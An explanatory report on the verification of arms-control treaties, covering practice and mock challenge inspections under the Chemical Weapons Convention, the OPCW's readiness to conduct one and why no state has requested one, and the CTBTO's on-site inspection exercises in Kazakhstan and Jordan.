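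In 1990 Britain and West Germany held practice inspections at each other's military sites. The German ambassador's summary is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1991). From 21 to 23 May, a British team with a British observer inspected an air force base in West Germany. From 18 to 21 June, the two countries swapped roles at an ammunition storage site in Britain. Officials from both governments controlled the exercises, and the teams practiced taking samples and using X-ray and mobile analytical equipment.

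Both governments concluded that inspectors could get the information they needed without learning unrelated secrets, and the ambassador said this was especially true of random selective access. His British colleague thought that Canada and the Netherlands had a similar experience in their joint trial at a Canadian base in West Germany.

These results are stronger evidence than those of the purely British trials, because a host has more reason to guard its secrets from foreign inspectors, who have less reason to take its word. But the two countries were allies who both wanted a treaty with strong inspections, so the inspectors had little incentive to collect secrets for their own governments and the hosts had little reason to be uncooperative.

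Britain also held practice challenge inspections at civil chemical plants. The 1989 paper had already noted that the time a plant needs to clean up would matter there. If staff can flush the pipes before inspectors arrive, letting the team choose which rooms to enter will not help much, because all of them may show no sign of banned work. Inspectors would then have to depend on records and on residues that the cleaning had missed.

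### Walker's advice

John Walker joined the Foreign Office's arms control research unit in 1985 and headed it from 2014 to 2020. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker, 2022), he still counted short-notice challenge inspections among the features that made the treaty a breakthrough.

At the 2002 workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited, Walker advised hosts to prepare each site carefully, stay flexible, and meet the inspectors twice a day to sort out problems. He also suggested using records that domestic law already requires to help explain a site's activities. Such records are useful because the host did not create them for the inspection, although a government that wanted to cheat could presumably falsify them too. Walker reminded hosts that the inspectors work for the OPCW, not the accusing state. Staff who forget this may treat every question as an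 accusation.

His warning about being too helpful applies to steering the visit, so it is compatible with Cooper's advice to build up goodwill by granting reasonable requests without fuss. Walker also wanted hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no specific security concern. Random selective access lets a host be friendly and forthcoming while the inspectors decide where to go. The team at the second ammunition depot had also guarded against being steered when it sealed the gates before taking the tour.

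Inspectors have 84 hours in all, and Walker advised them to keep an even pace and use everyone's expertise. The 1989 paper had suggested that each team include an expert in whatever the host claimed to be doing at the site. Such an expert can judge early whether the host's account is plausible, which helps the team decide where to look.

Walker also told inspectors to ask the host to explain anything that looked out of place, and to keep thinking about how a cheating host might deceive them. He warned that important clues are easy to miss. Tension rises if inspectors push too hard or hosts become too defensive, so a team has to stay suspicious without treating its hosts as liars.

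## Have later exercises made the OPCW ready for a real challenge inspection?

Walker's advice about pace applies once inspectors are on site. Before that, a team from The Hague has to get past a possible vote to block the inspection, fly to the host country and agree with the host on a perimeter around the site. Governments inspecting their own bases before 1993 had little chance to practise these steps. The OPCW has since trained inspectors in most of the separate tasks, but its recent readiness reports list no exercise in which a full-sized team ran the whole procedure against a host country. There is also no record of any state requesting a real challenge inspection.

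### The inspection clock

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries spent three days in Washington talking through an imaginary challenge inspection. Thomas Cataldo of the US Department of Defense wrote the scenario, and Tucker published it with a summary of the discussion. In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country, D.I.R.E., of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared chemical complex of about 700 acres with some 50 buildings. The US evidence is a doctor's conversation with a plant worker, an intercepted telephone call about missing ingredients, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

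The scenario gives most events a date and time, so it can illustrate the deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Step | Treaty limit for an undeclared site | 2002 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Request reaches the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council | None | 1 July, 7:45 a.m. |
| Council's last chance to stop the inspection | 12 hours after the request | 1 July, 7:45 p.m. |
| Director-General tells the host which site | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival | 2 July, 4:00 a.m. |
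| First inspectors land | As soon as possible | 2 July, 5:00 p.m. |
| Host begins recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival | 3 July, 5:00 a.m. (deadline) |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival | 3 July, 9:00 a.m. |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival | 4 July, 2:00 a.m. |
| Team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival | 7 July, 5:00 a.m. |
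| Inspection ends | 84 hours later, unless the host agrees to extend it | 10 July, 5:00 p.m. |

The voting rule strongly favours going ahead. Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all 41 Council members, or 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, neither takes part, and the inspection proceeds if nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. The workshop's participants noted that many Council representatives worked in Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from home, within 12 hours. Such delays would not hold up the inspectors, because a member who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes for the inspection.

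Once the vote has passed, the deadlines favour the host. If the host gets the minimum notice and uses all the time the treaty allows, it learns which site the inspectors want 48 hours before they reach the perimeter and 120 hours before they get inside. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. For the next 24, the host keeps the record itself, and the OPCW considered such self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to the workshop summary. The British estimated in 1989 that depot staff could ship out a considerable quantity of ammunition in 48 hours.

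Deadlines are shorter at most declared sites, where the host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of at most three hours. Hosts therefore get the most time at undeclared sites, where challenge inspections matter most because routine inspectors never visit.

### Thirty inspectors and too few seats

The scenario's team needed 30 inspectors. Two airlines flew daily from Amsterdam to D.I.R.E., but each could take only ten inspectors per flight for the next five days. The OPCW had no aircraft of its own, and had found it too expensive to buy some or to charter them from the UN World Food Programme. Four inspectors therefore flew ahead, and the other 26 followed a day later on three flights.

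The advance team hoped to start watching the gates immediately, but D.I.R.E. kept it at the airport, as the treaty allows, until the rest of the team had landed and officials had examined the six tonnes of equipment. The two sides settled the perimeter 28 hours after the first inspectors landed, four hours later than the treaty permits. After a five-hour bus ride, the team reached the site 33 hours after the first landing. D.I.R.E. then announced that nobody would go inside until 108 hours after the first landing, so the inspectors spent another 75 hours at the perimeter. The treaty requires hosts to give access "as soon as possible" and sets 108 hours as the outer limit. The US Department of Defense interpreted this as giving hosts an absolute right to the full 108 hours, though others disagreed.

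Cataldo invented the seat shortage, so the scenario cannot show how often flights would delay a team. But the treaty text alone shows that a host can delay inspectors for days without breaking a rule.

The inspectors faced different shortages during their 84 hours inside. The workshop expected them to work around the clock, each spending eight hours a day on active inspection, so a team of thirty had about ten people on the job at a time. While waiting outside, the team needed six people to cover two road gates and a highway bridge in pairs. Once the inspection began, D.I.R.E. told all the workers to stay at home and proposed to seal every gate but one. This freed inspectors for the search, but they had only the manager to question, and keys to several buildings were hard to find.

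Laboratory work was even slower. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. Setting up the laboratory takes four to six hours, and inspectors need to collect their samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends to be sure of having results when they leave, so they have the first 36 hours to decide what to sample. In the scenario, the inspectors asked to sample drums of apparent chemical waste on the last day, which by this estimate was too late to finish an analysis on site.

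The OPCW also ran its analyses through "blinding" software, which hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, the chemist learns only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, not which one, and cannot tell whether the match is exact or whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores any warfare agent not on the treaty's lists. The experts suggested that inspectors drop the software and offer to do every analysis in front of the host.

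Computer records were another weak point. The OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed. They also needed the host's permission.

### What a host owes when it refuses

D.I.R.E. refused the inspectors' request to sample the drums and offered them waste water from the treatment plant instead. In a research laboratory with 15 rooms, it opened five that were chosen at random by room number. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The escorts refused because it had not been selected in the random draw.

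Under managed access, a host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may take steps to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubt by other means, and to show that any room, container or vehicle they could not fully examine is unrelated to the suspected violation. The treaty suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway.

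By that standard, the waste water was a weak substitute. It could show what the plant had poured away, but told inspectors little about what was in the drums. D.I.R.E. did worse at the laboratory, where it treated the random draw as settling the matter, although it still had to give the inspectors some way to resolve their doubt about the secure area. Several experts thought the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing its five rooms. In their view, random selection works best for spaces that look alike from outside and serve the same purpose, such as a row of bunkers, whereas the rooms in a laboratory may be very different from one another.

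The duty to make every reasonable effort is still hard to enforce because inspectors cannot force their way in. They can describe in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, and the Executive Council decides how to interpret it. The experts expected a guilty host to prefer being reported as uncooperative to letting inspectors find filled shells, because the consequences would be milder.

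### Exercises with real teams

By 2002, eight countries had held trial challenge inspections, using teams of about ten. Under the workshop's rota, a team that size would have only three or four people inspecting at a time. Participants could learn about access and conduct from these trials, but the trials hardly tested how to move 30 people and six tonnes of equipment or how to coordinate sub-teams across a large site. Tucker organised the workshop largely to examine those problems.

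Several problems in these trials would be hard to fix in a treaty's text. During a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard. An inspection at a commercial chemical plant coincided with a change of shift, and dozens of vehicles drove out at once. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. The treaty exempts personal cars from inspection, so an employee could have driven home with incriminating papers.

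In a British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had orders to collect intelligence, with a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused the hosts of hiding essential information. Both sides had a point, but in a real case the television coverage would probably have damaged the host more than anything the observer could have seen. The experts concluded that hosts should show observers enough to confirm that the inspectors had done a thorough job.

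American military sites gave some of the worst opening briefings in these exercises, because staff tried to make them as uninformative as possible. Some of the best briefings came from chemical companies during routine inspections.

The OPCW's recent training concentrates on individual skills. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) reports 29 training events over the previous year, totalling 1,634 participant days. Eight chemists practised setting up a field laboratory in the Netherlands in February 2022, and seven inspectors practised reconnaissance and sampling at a Dutch munitions museum that April. The pandemic had disrupted some field exercises planned for 2021.

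Similar work continued over the next few years. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), ten people set up and ran a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic in December 2024, and 16 attended a workshop that month on the practical side of challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. In April 2025, 18 inspectors took a negotiation course. The exercise closest to a rehearsal was in Slovakia in May 2025, when 13 inspectors worked through complex scenarios using real warfare agents. Instructors assessed their reconnaissance, their sampling and how they documented each sample's custody.

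These courses address real weaknesses, because negotiation and interviewing matter as much as chemistry in a challenge inspection, and inspectors should handle nerve agent in training before they might encounter it at a suspect site. But the Slovak exercise involved less than half as many people as the team in the Washington scenario, and the OPCW's account doesn't mention a host government trying to protect a site, an argument over a perimeter or an 84-hour limit. In 2025 the OPCW asked its members to host more exercises together, which suggests that it wanted practice it could not arrange alone.

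Inspectors have also learned from real missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain, many of which tested the same skills under harder conditions than any training course. But Ukraine, for instance, requested the three visits that OPCW teams had made there by March 2026, and a government that invites inspectors has no reason to hold them at the airport.

### Visas, radios and aircraft

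The OPCW needs some paperwork that only its 193 members can supply. The treaty requires them to issue two-year visas to inspectors, name the airports or other points where a team may enter, provide clearance numbers for unscheduled aircraft, and tell the OPCW which radio frequencies inspectors may use. The two updates allow a comparison over three years.

| Members that had made the arrangement | May 2022 | May 2025 |
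|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 135 | 144 |
| Points of entry named | 138 | 142 |
| Permanent clearance number for unscheduled aircraft | 33 | 51 |
| Radio frequencies provided, or a quick way to get them | 82 | 86 |

Aircraft clearance improved most, but part of the gain came from members switching from annual to permanent clearance numbers. The number of further members renewing theirs each year fell from 39 to 15 in 2025. The number of members reporting radio frequencies barely rose. At a rate of four more members every three years, the remaining 107 would take about 80 years to report theirs. Inspectors can manage without a visa agreement if the host is willing to issue visas on the day, but a host that wants to delay an inspection can use any missing arrangement to do so.

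The airline problem of 2002 has not gone away either. In 2025 the OPCW was still asking members to promise aircraft at short notice.

Staff turnover makes it harder for the OPCW to retain what the exercises teach. Inspectors can normally serve for at most seven years, so an inspector trained in 2018 would have been due to leave by 2025. The OPCW reported in 2022 that fewer applicants had any background in chemical weapons. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW says they have passed on their experience. The organisation is probably ready to send a small, competent team and analyse what the team brings back. It has not yet shown that it can run a large inspection within the treaty's deadlines when the host uses all the time it is allowed.

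### No state has asked

The OPCW confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. Members had not requested an investigation of alleged use either, which is the treaty's separate procedure for looking into a reported chemical attack. There is no sign that any member has requested either one since, although Sudan has given governments a reason to consider doing so.

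Witnesses and journalists have accused Sudan's army of using chlorine in 2024 and 2025, which the government denies. In September 2026 the Washington Post published documents that it said pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed the material for the newspaper called it credible but said confirming it would require access to sites and witnesses. Negotiators created challenge inspections to provide such access.

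Governments have so far chosen to talk to Sudan rather than request a challenge inspection there. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), delivered in March, reports that the Director-General had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action on Sudan and that OPCW staff had no authority to act on their own. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported that by 23 November some members had formally asked Sudan for an explanation and the OPCW had offered technical help. Sudan may be a poor first case, because sending 30 inspectors into a war zone is dangerous. But the war does not explain why no government requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and 2023, when the war began.

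### Why governments hold back

A state that requests an inspection may face one in return. If the United States had requested one in Iran, Cuba could have requested one at Guantánamo Bay, the American base where Cuba alleged violations. Fear of retaliation may well deter governments with many secret sites from requesting inspections. It should matter less to those, like Britain, that have practised protecting such sites. It also does not explain why no state with few secrets has ever made a request.

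Protecting intelligence sources is a more serious difficulty. The treaty requires only a "concern", with no standard of proof, and the accuser need not reveal where its information came from. But inspectors who have 84 hours to cover 50 buildings need to know where to look. Anything an accuser tells the Executive Council goes to 41 governments and will probably leak. The Washington experts advised relying on press reports and other open sources where possible. Newspapers have already published much about the Sudan case, so the need to protect sources cannot be the main obstacle there.

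Cost explains less, though in 2002 the OPCW had no budget line for challenge inspections and would have had to cut routine ones to pay for them. Its members have found money when they wanted to, including €8.2 million in voluntary contributions to help Ukraine prepare for chemical incidents. Money may matter more from now on. Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

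The risk of a failed accusation is harder to dismiss. The experts thought a "whiff of cordite" was the most an inspection could realistically find, so an accuser would risk its credibility for a result that the host could present as an acquittal. In the scenario, inspectors found no listed chemicals and left with some questions unresolved, and D.I.R.E. demanded that the United States pay its expenses, its lost profits and punitive damages. The real treaty lets the Council consider charging an accuser for an abusive request, though finding abuse takes a two-thirds vote. The risk also grows as it deters states from making requests, because the longer they go without a challenge inspection, the more dramatic the first request will look and the more people will expect it to prove.

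Governments also have gentler options than a challenge inspection. Any member may ask another to explain itself, directly or through the Council, and the other must answer within ten days. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state that asked can call for a special session of all the members. A state may legally request an inspection without taking these steps, but the Washington experts thought many countries would see that as a "slap in the face". The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed talks then under way between the United States and Sudan. Trapp found that informal clarification, technical help and Council deadlines had dealt successfully with a range of shortfalls before the chemical attacks in Syria divided the membership.

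A request for clarification warns the accused state, which then has ten days to answer. If it has hidden shells, it can use that time to move them. The warning hardly matters when the concern is a late declaration or a disputed figure, but it could ruin an inspection meant to find a secret stockpile.

Politeness cannot be the whole explanation either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the US-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. Fear of offending Syria would not have stopped governments that were prepared to bomb it. They had less to gain from a challenge inspection, since OPCW teams were already working on Syria under other arrangements. The most plausible explanation is that an inspection puts a heavy political burden on the accuser for an uncertain result,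 while talks or a special mission usually carry a lighter one. That reasoning is weakest for a secret stockpile, where talking first may give the accused state time to destroy the evidence.

### Can an unused right deter?

The OPCW described challenge inspections in 2022 as "key deterrent elements" of the treaty. A government may decide against building a secret weapons plant because inspectors might visit it. If this deterrent worked perfectly, there would be no secret plants and little reason to request an inspection, so a record of no requests is consistent with success.

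But the same would be true if cheats had stopped taking the threat seriously. The accusations against Iran and Sudan show that governments have suspected violations without using their right to request a challenge inspection. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013, as Koblentz recalled, so the threat of inspection did not deter every member.

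The earlier arithmetic for random selective access can also show how much the non-use of challenge inspections might matter. The chance of exposing a cheat is the chance that anyone requests an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspection exposes the cheat. When an inspection was certain and had a 69% chance of exposing the cheat, a loss from exposure of about 45% of the gain from cheating was enough to deter it. If a government puts the chance of a request at one in twenty, its chance of exposure falls to about 3.5%, and the loss must be about 28 times the gain. Better training can make inspectors more likely to expose a cheat, but at that rate of requests even perfect inspectors would leave the chance of exposure at 5%.

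The one-in-twenty figure is only an illustration, and spies, defectors and satellites could also expose a cheat. But the value of the OPCW's training depends heavily on whether its members are willing to request challenge inspections. The Washington experts wanted one or two a year, so that a request would no longer be a diplomatic event, but they could not agree on how to begin. Some favoured requiring less evidence for a request, though they expected many members to object. The group warned that an unfounded request could do as much damage as making none.

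## What did the 2014 test-ban exercise in Jordan show?

The OPCW mostly trains its inspectors in separate skills, but the CTBTO has rehearsed nearly a whole inspection at once. In November 2014 it sent 40 inspectors to search about 1,000 square kilometres of Jordan, beside the Dead Sea, for the site of an imaginary nuclear explosion. Officials playing the accused government argued with them throughout. Within about a month the inspectors had found radioactive gases under an old quarry, of the kind a buried nuclear test would leave. The exercise is good evidence that a trained team can follow physical traces across a large area to one spot, but weaker evidence of how the team would fare against a host determined to stop it.

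### Thirty votes to begin

Under the test-ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023), any member may request an on-site inspection to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has taken place. The request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information the member gathered itself, or both. The chemical treaty requires only a "concern". In the 2002 Washington scenario, the American case rested partly on a doctor's conversation with a plant worker. That conversation could not support a test-ban request on its own.

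The CTBTO must pass the request to the accused state within six hours and ask for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. Approval requires votes from at least 30 of its 51 members.

An inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, whereas the test-ban Council must vote to approve one. Absent and undecided members therefore help the accuser under the chemical treaty and the accused under the test-ban treaty. If the accuser and the accused both have seats on the test-ban Council, neither votes, and 20 of the other 49 members can block the inspection by not voting for it.

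Once the Council has voted to approve a test-ban inspection, it takes another vote to stop it. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and they continue unless a majority of all members vote to stop them within 72 hours. An accused state therefore has its best chance of avoiding scrutiny before the inspectors arrive. It gets further chances if the team wants to drill or stay longer than 60 days, because each needs a majority in favour.

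Jenifer Mackby, who had been secretary of the treaty negotiations, watched the Jordan exercise as a technical observer. The dates below come from her *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015) and Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (2014).

| Step | Treaty limit | Jordan exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides on the request | 96 hours after the request | 3 November |
| Inspectors reach the host country | 6 days after the request | About 7 November |
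| Progress report | 25 days after approval | 22 November |
| End of the inspection | 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension | Findings exchanged on 6 December |

The team has six days to arrive, counted from the request and not from the vote. If the Council takes all 96 hours to decide, the team has two days left. The Jordan exercise began after the imaginary Council had approved the inspection, so it did not test the vote, which might well be the hardest step in a real case.

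The search area must be a single continuous block of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to an analysis of the treaty's protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A square of that size would be about 32 kilometres on each side and cover roughly 350 times the area of the chemical complex in the Washington scenario. Inspectors have weeks instead of 84 hours because they may not know where in that block to look.

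### A first attempt in Kazakhstan

The CTBTO held its first large exercise in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. In the scenario described by the Arms Control Association, a fictional state called Arcania said that it had closed the site in 1989 and that an earthquake had caused a tremor there on 22 August. Its neighbour Fiducia had its own information about suspicious activity before that date and requested an inspection.

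Real nuclear tests had contaminated the site, which made it awkwardly realistic. Johnson (2008) reported from the camp in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* that inspectors soon found patches of radiation, most of which seemed to predate the treaty. They detected no aftershocks to support Arcania's claim that there had been an earthquake.

Reviews of the earlier exercise found that many parts of the inspection system still needed development, and the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* concluded that the CTBTO could not work on all of them at once. The inspectors had used ten of the 17 techniques that the treaty permits. The United States, which has long experience of nuclear testing, was absent because it took no part in on-site inspection work under President George W. Bush. American experts did join the 2014 exercise in Jordan.

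### An invented explosion

In the Jordan scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months. At 5:54 a.m. on 28 October, monitoring stations recorded a magnitude 4 tremor in the fictional state of Maridia. They then detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear fission produces. A station in neighbouring Alluvia also detected it, and Alluvia requested an inspection. Maridia expressed outrage and said it had always supported the treaty.

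Nobody had ever tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan, so the organisers had to create the evidence of a test. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory chaired a task force that began work in November 2012 and considered 150 possible locations. Senior experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States wrote the scenario. Gordon MacLeod, the project manager, explained in *On-site inspections* (Oleson, 2015) that the planners asked how a real test would appear to the monitoring network, then worked backwards to conditions on the ground.

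The organisers set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals. They also injected radioactive gases into some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analysed them. The inspectors therefore had to choose sensible places to sample, collect the gas properly and recognise what the samples contained. But the exercise could not show whether gas from a nuclear explosion would have risen through the rock and reached their equipment. Mackby noted that a fully contained explosion might leak nothing, though this would be unusual.

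More than 200 people from 44 countries took part, bringing 150 tonnes of equipment in 431 pieces. Preparations took four years and included three build-up exercises in the last two years, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). Kimball reported an estimated cost of $10.3 million, including contributions in kind. Mackby later put the CTBTO's own spending at $10 million and contributions from the European Union and ten countries at another $10 million. The full cost may therefore have been nearer $20 million.

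The organisers also shortened the timetable. A real team could spend up to 25 days on the first stage and 130 days on the whole inspection. The team in Jordan had ten days for the first stage and about a month in all, and its members worked 12 to 14 hours a day.

### Narrowing the search

Under the treaty, inspectors are to begin with the least intrusive methods wherever possible. In Jordan, these methods also covered the most ground. One team flew over the whole area by helicopter with handheld cameras, looking for fresh landslides, scraped earth, new roads and roads that led nowhere. Others compared satellite images to see what had changed.

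Meanwhile, inspectors set out seismometers to detect aftershocks. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity, whose collapse causes small tremors that die away quickly. Mackby counted 18 monitoring stations, while Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, list a full set of 50, so they may be counting different things. By the end of the first stage, the network had recorded four local events. The inspectors identified one as an explosion and at least one other as a possible aftershock.

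By 20 November the inspectors had marked 29 places of interest, which they called polygons, on their maps. They had carried out 137 field missions, 35 of them to look at polygons from the ground. They drove and walked with radiation detectors, collected soil and plants, and rubbed plastic wrap over rocks to pick up dust. Within days they had dropped several polygons in the south and were concentrating on two, numbers 18 and 29.

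Slower methods became practical only once the search had narrowed this far. To look for a tunnel at polygon 18, inspectors measured tiny differences in gravity, which is slightly weaker above an empty space than above solid rock. They divided the ground into two-metre squares and marked where to take each reading. Covering the full 1,000 square kilometres at that spacing would take 250 million readings, while an area the size of a football pitch needs fewer than 2,000.

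Polygon 18 looked very suspicious. A short dirt road ended at newly laid stones and a locked, grated door in a hillside. The inspectors asked Maridia for permission to sample the air behind the door, and drew it out with a tube. Polygon 29, the old quarry, also looked suspicious. A pipe with wires coming out of it stuck up from the ground, the buildings were cracked, and someone had recently ploughed the land next to the site. Satellite photographs showed that workers had improved the access road since September.

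None of these clues proved that a nuclear test had taken place, because quarries have cracked buildings and new roads for ordinary reasons. The inspectors needed evidence that was harder to explain away, so they examined gas in the soil.

### The gas under the quarry

Xenon and argon are noble gases, so they hardly react with other substances and can seep up through cracks in rock. The inspectors brought in two geoprobes, truck-mounted machines that make holes up to about five metres deep. At the quarry they put tubes into the holes, drew air into a large balloon overnight, and compressed it into a tank for a portable laboratory at their base. They had to work fast because half of any xenon-133 decays in just over five days.

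By 2 December the laboratory had made several significant detections of radioactive xenon, in the forms xenon-133 and xenon-131m, in gas from the quarry. It also found argon-37, which forms when neutrons strike calcium in rock. The team found iodine-131 too, which, like the xenon, is a product of fission. Gregor Malich, the team leader, said afterwards that geophysical surveys at the same location had found signs consistent with a recent underground nuclear explosion.

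Maridia had an answer to each finding:

| Evidence | Maridia's explanation |
|---|---|
| Seismic tremor | An earthquake, in a region where three tectonic plates meet |
| Xenon in the air | A medical isotope plant that had been processing uranium from 20 to 31 October |
| Iodine-131 at the quarry | A spill of a radioactive tracer during a groundwater study |

The argon-37 evidence was also open to doubt, since limestone contains a lot of calcium and the quarry might naturally have a high level of argon-37. Each of these explanations is reasonable alone, but together they require an earthquake, an isotope plant and a spill to have produced the same evidence as a single explosion by chance. The isotope plant is the weakest explanation, because it could account for xenon drifting past a monitoring station but explains repeated detections in the soil of one quarry much less well.

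The inspectors could not declare Maridia guilty, because the treaty leaves that judgement to states. In their progress report, they noted only a "discrepancy" between Maridia's account and what they had found. On 6 December the two sides signed and exchanged a document of preliminary findings, but Maridia still maintained that no test had occurred. Malich could be more direct after the exercise, and called the radioactive traces "indicative of a nuclear explosion".

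Maridia disputed the source of the xenon but not its presence, which the procedures made hard to deny. Representatives of both sides examined each piece of equipment before and after it went into the field, and went through the data together. The inspectors split every sample in two, labelled both halves with barcodes and gave one half to Maridia.

### Arguments over access

The test-ban treaty's rules on managed access are much like the chemical treaty's, so a host that restricts access must still try to show its compliance by other means. About 25 people played the Maridian side, fewer than a real government would have used. They caused the most trouble at the two places that interested the inspectors most.

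One dispute began by accident, when an inspector wiped a pipe above the locked door at polygon 18 without asking permission and the cap came off in his hand. Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation, threatened to bar the team from the site if it happened again, and hinted that the inspector might have to leave the country. The inspector said that the hinge was already broken. The lapse gave the host a grievance just when the inspectors needed its cooperation, because they hoped to bring in their geoprobes the next day.

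The representative then said that permission for such heavy machines usually took three weeks. A wait that long would have run past the end of the exercise, and in a real inspection it would use up about a third of the basic 60 days. He also said that some landowners did not want inspectors on their property. In the end, Maridia delayed the geoprobes by only a few days, and they arrived on 26 November.

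At the quarry, the Maridians noticed the inspectors' interest and declared part of the site off limits, citing security risks. According to Mackby, the rules on managed access let a host close an area of four square kilometres. That is only 0.4% of the largest permitted search area, but it is more than 500 football pitches, and by then the inspectors were interested in places roughly the size of one pitch. A host that waits until the search has narrowed can therefore close off the whole target with one restriction. Even so, a geoprobe was soon making holes in the same polygon. Mackby does not explain how the two sides resolved this.

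Johnson saw a clearer bargain in Kazakhstan. The inspectors there wanted to fly over a closed area with equipment that measures gamma radiation. After several rounds of talks, the hosts agreed on condition that nobody on board carried a camera or binoculars. They had also discussed covering the helicopter's windows. The inspectors got the measurement they needed without a close look at whatever the hosts wanted to hide. Such a deal depends on having an instrument that can collect the information inspectors need without taking pictures.

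These disputes probably ended more easily than real ones would. A control team accompanied the inspectors and intervened to keep events within the scenario, so the length of a delay depended partly on how much obstruction the organisers would allow. Mackby reported that only the control team knew the scenario in advance. If the people playing Maridia did not know where the supposed explosion had happened, they had to work out what to protect by watching the inspectors. A real government would know the location and could prepare its restrictions and excuses before the inspectors arrived.

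### Faults and repairs

The exercise was a single successful search, and its designers had arranged the clues so that inspectors could narrow the area in a logical order. It therefore cannot support the claim by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, that it had shown it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. In a more careful preliminary assessment, John Walker, who headed the evaluation team, called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and clearly better than the 2008 exercise and the three build-up exercises.

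Experts at the exercise also described several faults to Mackby. Some inspectors missed obvious signs. The team underestimated travel times and did not study its data closely enough beforehand to rule out places where a nuclear test could not have happened. A high-resolution camera failed on an early overflight, and so did some of the radiation detectors. The experts thought staff should have run the equipment more often while it was stored in Vienna. They also thought the inspectors took too few samples and were slow to find the iodine-131. The laboratories analysed three to five samples a day, so more samples would have helped only if the team had chosen carefully which to analyse first.

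The CTBTO had tried out its aftershock network in Austria and Hungary, but the search area in Jordan ran from the shore of the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level, to mountains over 1,800 metres high. Gestermann, Sick and colleagues (2015), in *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection*, reported that this terrain limited the network considerably, in ways the build-up exercises had not led them to expect. They also found that inspectors need reliable records about the network itself to locate tremors accurately. Rodents gnawed through cables almost every day, and some of the data was lost as a result.

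Peter Sankey of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who helped write the scenario, wanted inspectors to upload and process information faster. A later comparison of the two exercises, summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*, similarly recommends better logistics and data integration.

The CTBTO planned to evaluate the exercise formally at workshops in Israel and Vienna in the first half of 2015. The workshops' conclusions and those of an external evaluation team were to feed into an action plan for the signatory states by the end of that year. Lampalzer (2015) wrote in *The 2014 Integrated Field Exercise* that the exercise had clearly demonstrated considerable progress since 2008. The comparison that two CTBTO staff members, Summers and Bramnik, drew up before the 2026 exercise is more useful for seeing which gaps remained.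 Some of its entries are below.

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Available for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | Full, 30 stations | Full, 50 stations | Yes, and stations can now transmit their data |
| Radioactive xenon | Not used | Full or partial, with help from signatory states | Yes |
| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Full or partial, with help from signatory states | Laboratory analysis away from the site; field equipment in development |
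| Gravity mapping | Not used | Full | Yes |
| Active seismic surveys | Not used | Partial | Yes, with a contractor |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | Concept only |

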